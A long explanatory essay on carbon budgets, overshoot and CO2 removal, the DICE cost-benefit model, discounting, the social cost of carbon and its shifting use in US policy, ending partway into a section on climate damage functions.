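Myles Allen and colleagues ran a simple climate model many times with different settings and emission paths. They found that the peak warming from CO2 depended on the total amount emitted and hardly at all on when people emitted it. A trillion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 billion tonnes of CO2, would most likely cause 2°C of warming, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had emitted about half of that by the time of the study. Damon Matthews and colleagues estimated the ratio of warming to total emissions directly, from observations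 and more detailed models, and got 1.0 to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon.

Malte Meinshausen and colleagues put the result into a form governments could use. Including the effects of other gases, they calculated that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2049 would leave a 25 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, and that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would raise the chance to 50 percent. People have now emitted roughly 1,000 billion tonnes since 2000, with more than twenty years of the period left.

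The ratio that Matthews and colleagues measured is the TCRE. The IPCC's central estimate for it is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. (The figures below are in gigatonnes, or Gt, each a billion tonnes.)

Warming rises in a nearly straight line with cumulative CO2 emissions over the range that matters for policy, because two effects nearly cancel. The first is that each extra ppm of CO2 warms the planet less than the one before. With a climate sensitivity of 3°C, going from 280 to 350 ppm eventually adds about 0.97°C, while going from 350 to 420 ppm adds only about 0.79°C. The second is that the oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each extra tonne as total emissions grow, so later tonnes raise the concentration by more.

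The timing of emissions matters little for a related reason. When emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing CO2, which lowers its concentration in the atmosphere and cools the surface. But as the deep ocean catches up with past warming, it draws less heat from the surface, which has a warming effect. These effects are about equal, so the temperature stays roughly where it was when emissions ended. Holding the temperature steady therefore requires net zero CO2 emissions, and a tonne emitted in 1960 causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted today.

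No physical law guarantees that the cancellation is exact. Andrew MacDougall and colleagues compared eighteen models in 2020 and found that, fifty years after emissions stopped, the temperature had changed by between −0.36 and +0.29°C, with an average close to zero. The straight line also applies only to CO2. Methane breaks down in the air after about a decade, so the warming it causes depends much more on the current rate of emission than on the total emitted. A tonne of methane emitted in 1960 has almost no effect now. Scientists therefore have to handle methane separately from the carbon budget.

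### The calculation, term by term

The remaining carbon budget is the warming still available for CO2, divided by the warming per tonne, with two deductions:

budget = (T_limit − T_past − T_other − T_delayed) ÷ TCRE − E_feedback − E_since

- T_limit is the temperature limit.
- T_past is human-induced warming over the most recent decade.
- T_other is the further warming expected from everything except CO2.
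- T_delayed is the warming still to come from past CO2 after emissions stop, known as the zero emissions commitment.
- E_feedback is an allowance for processes that the other terms miss, such as CO2 and methane from thawing permafrost.
- E_since is the CO2 emitted since the middle of that decade, because T_past describes the climate at the midpoint and not at the end.

For the 1.5°C limit, Forster and colleagues use 1.24°C of past warming and 0.10°C of future warming from other causes. They take the delayed warming as zero, the central estimate. This leaves 0.16°C for CO2:

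0.16°C ÷ 0.45°C per 1,000 Gt ≈ 360 Gt.

People emitted 213 Gt between the middle and the end of the decade, and the feedback allowance is 7 Gt. Subtracting both leaves about 140 Gt. The published budget is 130 Gt from the start of 2026, and the difference presumably comes from rounding the inputs. At the current emissions rate of about 42 Gt a year, the published budget would last a little more than three years.

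Forster and colleagues take the 0.10°C for other causes from emission scenarios in which the world reaches net zero CO2 and also cuts other pollutants. The median cuts between 2020 and 2050 are about 50 percent for methane, 20 percent for nitrous oxide and 80 percent for sulphur dioxide. Cutting methane cools the planet, while cutting sulphur dioxide, which forms reflective particles, warms it, although the cleaner air saves many lives. The 130 Gt therefore shrinks if governments don't also halve methane emissions. Three Swiss-based researchers, including Reto Knutti, reached a similar conclusion for the higher Paris limit, writing in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026) that net-zero CO2 targets need stringent methane cuts alongside them.

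At current emissions, the carbon budget for 1.5°C runs out in early 2029, before the temperature trend reaches that limit around 2030. The budget already allows for warming that has yet to appear, and the delayed effect of past CO2 may be either warming or cooling.

### How far small changes move the result

Because the calculation divides by a small number, small errors in temperature become large errors in tonnes. Changing the estimate of past warming by 0.05°C moves the budget by about 110 Gt, nearly all that is left for 1.5°C. The likely range for past warming is much wider, from 1.0 to 1.5°C, and at the top of it no budget is left. The budget can also be about 200 Gt higher or lower depending on how well the world cuts other pollutants. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that uncertainty about past warming could shift the budget by 550 Gt in either direction, and uncertainty about delayed warming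 by 420 Gt.

The remaining carbon budget also depends on how global temperature is defined. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC gave a budget of 580 Gt for an even chance of staying within that limit when it used air temperature everywhere. The budget rose to 770 Gt when it used sea surface temperature over the oceans, which had warmed slightly less. The difference of 190 Gt was more than four years of emissions, and the Paris Agreement does not specify which definition to use.

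Errors in counting emissions are small by comparison. The November 2026 edition of the *Global Carbon Budget*, a yearly account of the world's CO2, raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 Gt a year. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) says this was largely because concrete absorbs less CO2 than researchers had thought. Over six years, the revision adds up to less than 2 Gt.

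Scientists publish budgets for several probabilities, but these percentages cover only the uncertainty in TCRE, not the uncertainty in past warming, delayed warming or the response to other pollutants. If TCRE is at the top of its likely range, 0.63°C, the 0.16°C left for CO2 corresponds to about 250 Gt, which leaves some 30 Gt after the deductions. That is the published budget for an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. A reader might mistake this percentage for overall confidence in the outcome.

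Forster and colleagues give these budgets, in Gt of CO2 from the start of 2026:

| Limit | 17% chance of staying below | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Years at current emissions, for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 340 | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| 1.7°C | 930 | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 12 |
| 2°C | 1,800 | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 25 |

The smallest budget in the table, 30 Gt, is less than one year of emissions. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimated that this budget would run out during 2026.

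A government that supports "2°C" can mean a remaining budget of 1,050 Gt or 690 Gt of CO2, depending on how much risk it accepts, a difference of almost nine years of emissions. Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov illustrated this problem with the Greenland ice sheet. The Paris Agreement's phrase "well below 2°C" doesn't specify a probability either. One reader could take it as a high chance of staying under 2°C and another as an even chance of staying under 1.7°C, which allows considerably less CO2.

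The uncertainty also matters more for 1.5°C than for 2°C. An error of 200 Gt is about a fifth of the even-chance budget for 2°C, so that budget is still a usable guide to how fast emissions must fall. For 1.5°C, the same error is larger than the 130 Gt budget itself, which is therefore best read as very little and possibly nothing.

### Why the published figure keeps changing

In 2021 the IPCC estimated the budget for an even chance of 1.5°C at 500 Gt from the start of 2020. The 2026 figure is 370 Gt lower. About 250 Gt of the fall is simply CO2 that people emitted in the six years between. Roughly another 100 Gt comes from improved models of aerosols, which indicate that cleaner air will uncover more warming than the IPCC had assumed. A newer set of scenarios took off about 10 Gt, and a slightly higher estimate of past warming took off a few tens more. (The parts are approximate and don't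 add up exactly.)

So emissions accounted for about two-thirds of the fall, and a correction for the other third. Corrections have also made the budget larger. In 2018 the IPCC's budgets for 1.5°C were about 300 Gt larger than those in its previous assessment, mainly because researchers had begun to count from the observed warming of recent years. Many of the earlier models had simulated slightly too much warming for the amount of CO2 emitted so far. Because so little warming remained before the limit, this error removed most of the calculated budget. As a result, credible estimates supported the claim in 2017 that the 1.5°C budget was almost gone, and a year later the claim that more than ten years of emissions remained.

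The 2025 and 2026 editions of the update by Forster and colleagues show the problem on a smaller scale. Both gave a remaining budget of 130 Gt for 1.5°C, the first counting from the start of 2025 and the second from the start of 2026, although people emitted about 42 Gt during 2025. At that rate, 130 Gt lasts about three years, so the headline *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* was accurate in 2025 and would still have been accurate in 2026.

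A revision of the temperature record explains at least part of this. A year of emissions causes about 0.02°C of warming (42 Gt × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 Gt), so lowering the estimate of past warming by that much is enough to offset it. The earlier edition put human-induced warming at 1.36°C for 2024, and the later one put it at 1.37°C for 2025, a rise of 0.01°C where the trend would have added almost 0.03°C. Forster and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to a new version of one of the main temperature datasets, which slightly lowered the estimate of historical warming. The year's emissions still caused warming, but the estimate of past warming happened to fall by about as much.

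The most recent figure looks more generous, but it is not. On 10 November 2026 the Global Carbon Project, the research network behind the *Global Carbon Budget*, put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 Gt. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) equates this to less than four years of emissions, which it projects at a record 43.3 Gt for 2026. (Fossil emissions fell slightly, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies, but emissions from fires and forest loss rose by more.)

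The previous edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026), gave 170 Gt for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, 525 Gt for 1.7°C and 1,055 Gt for 2°C. All three match the average of the IPCC's 2021 budget and the 2025 budget from Forster and colleagues, after deducting emissions up to the end of 2025 from both. Deducting emissions up to the end of 2026 instead leaves 207 Gt of the IPCC's 1.5°C budget and 87 Gt of the newer one. Their average is 147 Gt, which rounds to 150. If the 150 Gt was calculated this way, it counts from the start of 2027, and the comparable figure from Forster and colleagues is 87 Gt.

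For 1.5°C, where the choice changes the answer by two-thirds, the newer estimate alone seems the better guide. Averaging it with the IPCC's figure smooths the jumps from one year to the next, but that figure is five years old and doesn't reflect what researchers have since learned about aerosols.

### Discipline or delay

WBGU's two emission paths had already shown that postponing cuts makes them steeper, and with today's budgets the effect is large. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the total emitted is half the starting rate times the number of years. Starting from 42 Gt a year, a budget of 500 Gt (an even chance of limiting warming to 1.7°C) allows about 24 years, with emissions falling by about 1.8 Gt each year to reach zero around 2050. Holding emissions steady for five years first would use up 210 Gt. The remaining 290 Gt would then allow only 14 years of decline, at about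 3 Gt a year. For 1.5°C, emissions would have to fall in a straight line to zero in about six years from the start of 2026, and no government plans anything close to that.

Bård Lahn, a Norwegian researcher who has written histories of the carbon budget, argued in 2021 that it changed the main question in climate policy from the best rate of future emissions to how much more people could emit before they had to stop altogether. Under a target of 20 or 60 percent cuts, every industry can hope that others will do the cutting, but a finite budget means that net emissions must eventually end. Lahn credited much of the change to the ordinary assessment work of the IPCC, which made the budget prominent in 2013.

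Oliver Geden, a German political scientist, was much more sceptical about the effect on governments. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, he accused scientific advisers of helping politicians to avoid the consequences of their own limits. He argued that the budget for 2°C should have been running out, but modellers kept it open by assuming that people would remove large amounts of CO2 from the air later in the century. Advisers could then say year after year that little time was left but the goal was still within reach. Later generations would have to remove the CO2 emitted beyond the budget.

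Geden proposed in 2016 that governments use net zero emissions as their target instead. A country, a city or a steel company can tell whether its own emissions are heading towards zero, and its critics can too. This answers Victor and Kennel's complaint that no single country can miss a temperature limit by itself.

Glen Peters, a researcher at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO who also works on the *Global Carbon Budget*, made a more technical objection in 2018, urging researchers to stop presenting a single number. The 1.5°C budget would last another twenty years at current emissions by one published estimate and was already used up by another. Peters thought both were defensible because they rested on different but reasonable definitions. With such a wide range, a government that wants to delay can cite the larger budget, and one that has already missed its targets can wait for a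 revision.

Geden and Peters are right about the 1.5°C budget. If a budget can stay at 130 Gt through a year of record emissions, no one can use it to hold anyone to account for that year. Their objections are weaker for 2°C, where the remaining budget is several times the likely revisions. A net-zero target also cannot fully replace a budget, because the date alone does not determine the warming. A world that cuts emissions steadily from 42 Gt a year to zero between 2026 and 2050 emits about 500 Gt. If it instead kept emissions level until shortly before 2050 and then stopped, it would emit twice as much by the same date, adding more than 0.2°C of warming. Governments need something like a budget to tell these paths apart, even if it is uncertain by a hundred gigatonnes.

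The carbon budget is global, and how countries should divide it is a separate dispute about fairness. But the budget's size affects that dispute, because when little remains, a poor country can have a reasonable share only if rich countries have already stopped emitting.

### How far an overshoot can be undone

Every 1.5°C budget that Forster and colleagues list is still above zero, but only because the calculation leaves out most of the uncertainties. When they include uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and missing feedbacks, the budgets for a high probability of staying below low temperature limits become negative. A negative budget means the world would exceed the limit even if CO2 emissions stopped today, and returning below it would take net removal of CO2 from the air. Scientists call a temporary exceedance an overshoot.

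The simplest calculation assumes that the linear relationship between emissions and warming also holds when CO2 is removed. Lowering the temperature by 0.1°C then requires removing about 220 Gt more CO2 than people emit, which is over five years of today's emissions. Current removal is far smaller. The Global Carbon Project estimates that newly planted and regrown forests offset about half of the 3.8 Gt emitted each year by permanent deforestation, and that all newer methods together remove less CO2 in a year than fossil sources emit in half an hour. Even if all CO2 emissions stopped tomorrow, forest planting and regrowth at today's rate would take more than a century to lower the temperature by 0.1°C.

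The reverse calculation is also only approximate. When people remove CO2 from the air, the oceans and land release some of what they absorbed earlier, so the concentration falls by less than the amount removed. Emissions also raise the concentration by less than the amount emitted, because the oceans and land absorb part of every tonne. However, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues found in 2021 that emitting a given amount of CO2 raises the concentration by more than removing the same amount lowers it. Forster and colleagues judge that treating the two effects as equal is probably fine for a small overshoot but becomes less reliable as the overshoot grows. Reversing a large overshoot would therefore require removing more than a tonne of CO2 for each tonne emitted beyond the budget.

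Even a complete return to 1.5°C would not restore everything. The sea would keep rising for centuries because the deep ocean would still be warming and the ice sheets would still be adjusting, and species that had died out would stay extinct. For parts of the climate with tipping points, the length of the overshoot matters as well as its height. Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed in 2021 that a slow system such as an ice sheet can pass its threshold for a while and still recover if the temperature comes down soon enough, but coral reefs die too quickly to benefit.

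The temperature also might not come down as planned. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues examined what would happen if the climate turned out to be more sensitive than the central estimate. Emission cuts designed for a small overshoot would then produce a larger one, and the temperature could still be rising when emissions reached net zero. They concluded that, to guard against this, the world would need the capacity to remove several hundred gigatonnes of CO2 beyond what its plans already require. That amount exceeds the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

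## How cost-benefit models calculate an optimal level of warming

Economists built cost-benefit models to assess whether a temperature limit is worth its cost, which a carbon budget does not show. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus developed around 1990 and has revised several times since. DICE calculates the amount of warming instead of starting from a set limit on CO2, as his 1975 model did. Nordhaus received a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

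### DICE, equation by equation

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It represents the world as a single economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward in five-year steps from 2020. The first equation gives output:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

- Q is world output after climate costs.
- A is productivity, K is capital (machines, buildings and so on) and L is population, which stands in for labour.
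- γ, about 0.3, sets how strongly output responds to capital.
- Ω is the fraction of output lost to climate damage.
- Λ is the fraction spent on cutting emissions.

Productivity and population follow outside projections. Warming can therefore reduce output in a given year, but it can't slow technical progress.

Emissions follow from output:

E = (σ × Y + E_land) × (1 − μ)

Here Y is output before the two deductions, σ is the CO2 emitted per unit of output without climate policy, and E_land is CO2 from land use. The control rate μ is the fraction of emissions that policy eliminates, so μ = 1 means net zero. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that σ falls by 1.5 percent a year at first, even without new policies.

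A simple carbon cycle then converts emissions into a concentration, and a two-part temperature equation converts the concentration into warming. One part responds quickly, like the upper ocean, and the other slowly, like the deep ocean. The settings give a climate sensitivity of 3°C.

Warming feeds back into the economy through the damage function:

Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

T is warming since 1765, and the two ψ terms determine the size of the loss. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate damage at 3.1 percent of output for 3°C of warming and 7.0 percent for 4.5°C, which corresponds to ψ₁ = 0 and ψ₂ ≈ 0.0034. The evidence for these estimates is limited, especially above 4°C.

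The cost of cutting emissions is

Λ = θ₁ × μ^θ₂

where θ₁ is the cost of eliminating all emissions, as a fraction of output. It starts at 11 percent in 2020 and falls to 2.7 percent by 2100. The exponent θ₂ is about 2.6, which makes the first cuts cheap: halving emissions costs only about a sixth as much as ending them.

The last equation defines the goal, total welfare:

W = Σ L × [c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)] × Π

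The sum runs over all periods. Consumption per person is c, and Π is a discount factor that shrinks with time. The parameter η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (Barrage and Nordhaus write it as φ.)

A computer then varies the share of output that people save and the control rate μ in each period to search for the highest W. Both saving and cutting emissions lower consumption now and raise it later. Saving does this by adding to capital, which raises later output, and cutting emissions does it by reducing damage. In DICE, climate policy therefore competes with ordinary investment.

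Warming on the optimal path in DICE reaches 2.6°C in 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. Emissions on that path are 39 percent below the uncontrolled level in 2050 and 84 percent below it in 2100. The present value of all future consumption is 6,659 trillion dollars at the optimum. It is about 0.2 percent lower under a 2°C limit, at 6,647 trillion, and about 1.8 percent lower under current policies, at 6,540 trillion. Because the results for the optimum and the 2°C limit are so close, DICE is a poor guide to choosing between them, but it is much better for judging whether current policies are enough.

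These figures also depend on the assumption that every country takes part and applies the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. Meeting any given limit would cost more if some countries stayed out or carbon prices differed.

### The Stern–Nordhaus dispute over discounting

The costs of cutting emissions start now, while most of the benefits arrive decades later. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which economists usually derive from a rule named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

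r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, reduces the weight of people's welfare only because they live later. The term ηg reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer and so gain less from an extra dollar. With η = 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and with η = 2, a quarter as much.

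In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, allowing only for the chance that humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, his discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent for ρ and 2 for η at the time, which gives a rate of 4.3 percent with growth of 1.4 percent.

Suppose that emissions today will cause 1,000 dollars of damage in 100 years. The present value is

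1,000 ÷ 1.014^100 ≈ 249 dollars at Stern's rate, and

1,000 ÷ 1.043^100 ≈ 15 dollars at Nordhaus's.

A government that follows Stern should spend up to 249 dollars now to prevent the damage, and one that follows Nordhaus should spend no more than 15. The economist Robert Pindyck reported in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) that Stern's recommended cuts implied a value of over 200 dollars per tonne of CO2, while Nordhaus had estimated 11 dollars. Stern and Nordhaus used different models, but Pindyck attributed most of the gap to the discount rate.

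Stern argued on ethical grounds that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their suffering for less. Nordhaus replied that the discount rate should match the returns people actually earn on investments. If ordinary capital yields more than emission cuts do, a society could invest in capital instead and leave its descendants better off. This works only if somebody makes the investment and the proceeds reach the people whom warming harms. No fund exists to do this, and many of those people will live in poor countries.

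Stern's position on η is harder to defend. About half of the gap between the two rates comes from η, and a low η means caring rather little about whether a dollar goes to someone rich or poor. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who shared Stern's concern about the climate, made this objection and calculated that, under Stern's assumptions, people in a very simple economy would have to save 97.5 percent of their income for their descendants. A person can therefore agree with Stern that future lives count equally and still arrive at a rate well above 1.4 percent.

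DICE-2023 adjusts its discount rate for risk in two ways. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a safe return of 2 percent and a premium of 5 percent for the general risk of the economy. They assume that investments in cutting emissions carry half of that risk, so the near-term rate is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 percent. They acknowledge that the evidence for the one-half is thin. The rate then declines over time because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. For example, if the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, then 1,000 dollars in 100 years is worth either 370 dollars today or about 1 dollar. The average is about 185 dollars, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent.

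### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the present money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. DICE yields it as a by-product:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) ÷ (∂W/∂C)

The first term is the welfare lost when emissions in a given year rise by a tonne. Dividing by the welfare gained from an extra dollar of consumption, C, converts the loss into money. In DICE-2023, a tonne emitted in 2020 costs 66 dollars if current policies continue and 50 dollars on the optimal path, where each extra tonne does less harm because there is less warming.

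A rough calculation gives similar numbers. The IPCC's estimate of TCRE implies that a tonne of CO2 warms the planet by 0.45 trillionths of a degree. In the DICE damage function, a further degree of warming near 2°C costs about 1.4 percent of output. With world output at about 130 trillion dollars, the tonne causes roughly 80 cents of damage a year. If that damage grows by 2 percent a year along with the economy, its present value in dollars is 0.8 ÷ (r − 0.02), where r is the discount rate. The table compares this with what Barrage and Nordhaus found when they ran the full model with constant discount rates.

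| Discount rate | Rough calculation | DICE-2023, for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $27 | $32 |
| 4% | $40 | $49 |
| 3% | $81 | $87 |
| 2% | No finite value | $176 |
| 1% | No finite value | $485 |

The rough one-line formula fails at discount rates of 2 percent and below because damage then grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it. At higher rates, its result is within about a fifth of the full DICE model's. This number depends mostly on the discount rate and the damage function, and fairly little on the rest of DICE.

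*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* used a separate model, GIVE, and estimated the social cost of CO2 at 185 dollars with a 2 percent discount rate, close to the 176 dollars from DICE. Its range was 44 to 413 dollars. Barrage and Nordhaus were surprised by how well estimates from different sources agreed once the discount rate was the same.

Economists want this number so they can work out how large a carbon tax should be. Metcalf and Stock (2017) explain in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* that the classic remedy for pollution is to charge polluters for the damage that one more tonne of emissions causes. Companies then make every cut that costs less than the damage it prevents.

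### How the optimum moved

Both results have changed a good deal between versions of DICE.

| Version | Optimal warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon under existing policies (year of emission) |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | About 2.6°C | About $8 (2005) |
| DICE-2013 | About 3.3°C | $19 (2015) |
| DICE-2016 | 3.5°C | $31 (2015) |
| DICE-2023 | 2.6°C | $66 (2020) |

The figure for DICE-2013 comes from *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, which puts that model's optimum 0.2°C below that of DICE-2016. The dollar amounts are in prices of different years, but inflation of about 30 percent between 2005 and 2019 explains little of the rise. The two columns need not change together, because the optimum also depends on how much emission cuts cost and how fast the economy grows.

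Between 2016 and 2023 the optimal level of warming fell by 0.9°C, mostly because Nordhaus and Barrage changed their assumptions. They almost doubled the estimated damage at each temperature, revised the discounting and the carbon cycle, and let policy control methane and other gases as well as CO2. The new optimum is still well above the Paris limits.

In *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) had already calculated a lower optimal level of warming. They kept the DICE framework but recalibrated its carbon cycle and temperature equations and used higher damage estimates. They also revised the assumptions about greenhouse gases other than CO2, allowed for technologies that remove CO2, and limited how fast the economy could decarbonise. They ran the model with many experts' views on how to weigh the welfare of different generations, instead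 of a single discount rate. The optimal path was consistent with 2°C for about three-quarters of those views and with 1.5°C for about a third.

These shares measure expert opinion, not the probability that 2°C is the correct answer. But they do show that cost-benefit analysis doesn't inherently conflict with the Paris Agreement. In Barrage and Nordhaus's own model runs, 2°C also passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 percent, or if damage is about three times their main estimate.

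### An optimum or a limit

Modellers can also impose a temperature limit in DICE and find the cheapest emissions path that stays within it, as in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, a study of the damage from flying. The discount rate then still affects the timing of the cuts, but not the limit.

A model can calculate an optimal temperature only after its users decide how much future welfare is worth and how to price every kind of damage. If they set a limit instead, they judge which outcomes are unacceptable, and the model only calculates the cost of avoiding them. WBGU took this approach when it defined its tolerable window in 1995. People who disagree about discounting, or who refuse to price a lost species, can still agree on a limit. However, a limit chosen without considering costs may turn out to be extremely expensive to meet.

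The 1.5°C limit shows the drawback. Barrage and Nordhaus found that meeting it would require cutting emissions almost to zero within five years, and that doing so by shrinking the economy would cut output by about 75 percent. They classed the limit as infeasible, which is consistent with the small remaining carbon budget, although their model run did not allow warming to exceed the limit temporarily.

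Barrage and Nordhaus obtained a social cost of carbon of 75 dollars under the 2°C limit, 50 percent more than on the optimal path. They interpret such a limit as equivalent to assuming that damage rises sharply above 2°C. A government that does not expect such a rise needs another reason for the limit, such as caution about risks that the damage function leaves out.

Until 2009, British officials valued emissions in policy appraisals by the damage they were thought to cause. Since then, officials have used the cost of meeting the country's emission targets, which their 2021 guidance put at £280 per tonne for 2030.

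### The official American number

The United States has made the most prominent official use of the social cost of carbon. Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces this use to a 2008 court ruling on fuel efficiency standards, after which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to count climate damage when it assessed new rules. Under President Obama, a group of agencies agreed on common estimates in 2010. They put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2030 at 50 dollars, using a 2.5 percent discount rate.

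The number then changed with each administration. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group. The EPA then counted only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Its estimates in a 2019 rule on power plants ranged from 1 to 8 dollars. President Biden restored the group in 2021. In 2023 the EPA published new estimates of 140 to 380 dollars for 2030, counting global damage and using discount rates of 1.5 to 2.5 percent. Canada based its official values on the EPA's new method the same year.

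On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates. The Transportation Department stopped using them nine days later, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). In May, Clark (2025) told agencies in the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, even where they must count the tonnes. He expected the exceptions required by law to be "few to none". The order replaced a central figure of 190 dollars per tonne, according to Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025).

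Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great and that dollar figures would mislead the public. Some of the uncertainties he listed are real difficulties, including the discount rate and future economic growth. He also listed doubt about whether greenhouse gases are changing the climate at all, but the evidence does not support that doubt. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped introduce the American estimates, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

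In February 2026, the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It estimated that the repeal could benefit Americans by as much as 1 trillion dollars over 25 years, but it left out the cost of the additional emissions. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the EPA did so because the uncertainty in the estimates would exceed the small warming caused by the repeal. By that reasoning, an agency could leave out the climate cost of almost any single policy, since each one changes the temperature only slightly. Resources for the Future estimates that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks would cause a net loss of at least 700 billion dollars by 2050. Part of the difference comes from fuel savings, most of which the EPA also left out.

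Leaving the damage out of a cost-benefit calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. The lowest estimate from the DICE-2023 runs is 32 dollars, with a 5 percent discount rate.

### Pindyck's charge and the replies

Pindyck had called the models "close to useless" for policy long before the White House rejected their results. *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) objected that some arbitrary inputs have huge effects on the results, that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about catastrophes. Modellers can choose a low discount rate to support strict policy or a high one to oppose it. In his 2015 paper, Pindyck concluded that the models can produce "almost any result one desires" and make an opinion look like science.

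The American record supports much of this. Official estimates rose from a few dollars to a few hundred within four years, while the science changed far less.

Some modellers deal with uncertainty by drawing each input at random from a range, running the model thousands of times and averaging the results. Pindyck thought this gained nothing, because nobody knows the right ranges either. He compared three plausible distributions for future warming that had the same average and spread, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent the warming. He also wrote that uncertainty about climate sensitivity had grown and would probably persist, but in 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

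In *The role of integrated assessment models in climate policy* (2015), Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock answered from the standpoint of a government agency. An agency that writes a rule on car engines has to give emissions some value, and a court may strike down a value that looks arbitrary. Metcalf and Stock compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and found that each failed several of their tests. They treated the official estimate as something to be updated regularly, and thought its credibility should come from that process more than from any one figure. Events since 2017 pose a problem for this view, because an administration that disliked the result was able to abolish the process.

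Barrage and Nordhaus defend the models more modestly. They acknowledge that damage estimates are highly uncertain and that DICE simplifies a great deal, but they argue that a simple model can clearly show the trade-off society makes between consumption today and consumption later. Pindyck accepts the models as teaching devices but objects when governments use their results as forecasts or to set taxes.

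Pindyck proposes asking experts directly about catastrophes. As an illustration, he supposed that in 50 years there might be a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of world output, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5 percent. The social cost of carbon is then the present value of avoiding that loss divided by the emission cuts needed to avoid it. The method is easy to follow and concentrates on the risks that matter most, but Pindyck admits that it still needs a discount rate. Over 50 years, Stern's rate gives the loss about four times as much weight as Nordhaus's does.

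## Estimating the damage from warming, including catastrophe

Pindyck objects that damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and Barrage and Nordhaus call the subject "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics". Published estimates of the loss at 3°C of warming range from about 2 percent to more than 50 percent of world output.

The oldest way to build a damage function is to add up the damage in each sector. Researchers estimate what a given amount of warming would do to crops, energy use, coastal property, health and so on, put a price on each effect and sum the prices. This shows where the damage comes from, but any effect that nobody has studied counts as zero. EPRI's *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts* (2017), a review from an American electricity research institute, notes that market prices can inform estimates for farming, forestry and coastal property, while the loss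 of biodiversity is intangible.

A second approach is to collect published estimates of global damage and fit a curve through them. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (Tol, 2022) lists sector-by-sector sums, expert opinion, models of whole economies and statistical studies among the methods behind these estimates. In the third approach, which is purely statistical, economists measure how output responded to past temperatures and apply that response to future warming.

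### From 3°C to 6°C

The damage function in earlier versions of DICE came from a survey of studies. Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, fitted a quadratic curve and added 25 percent for damage the studies left out. They estimated a loss of 2.04 percent of income (±2.21 points) at 3°C and 8.06 percent at 6°C.

For DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus assembled the figure for 3°C from parts. Newer studies gave 1.62 percent, an estimate for tipping points added 1 percent, and the last 0.5 percent was their own judgment about everything else. Nearly half of the total of 3.12 percent therefore comes from one tipping-point study and a judgment. Dividing by 3² gives the coefficient ψ₂, and at 6°C the loss is

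0.003467 × 6² ≈ 12.5 percent,

four times as much as at 3°C. (The increase over the 2.04 percent from the 2017 survey is closer to half than to the near doubling that Barrage and Nordhaus describe.)

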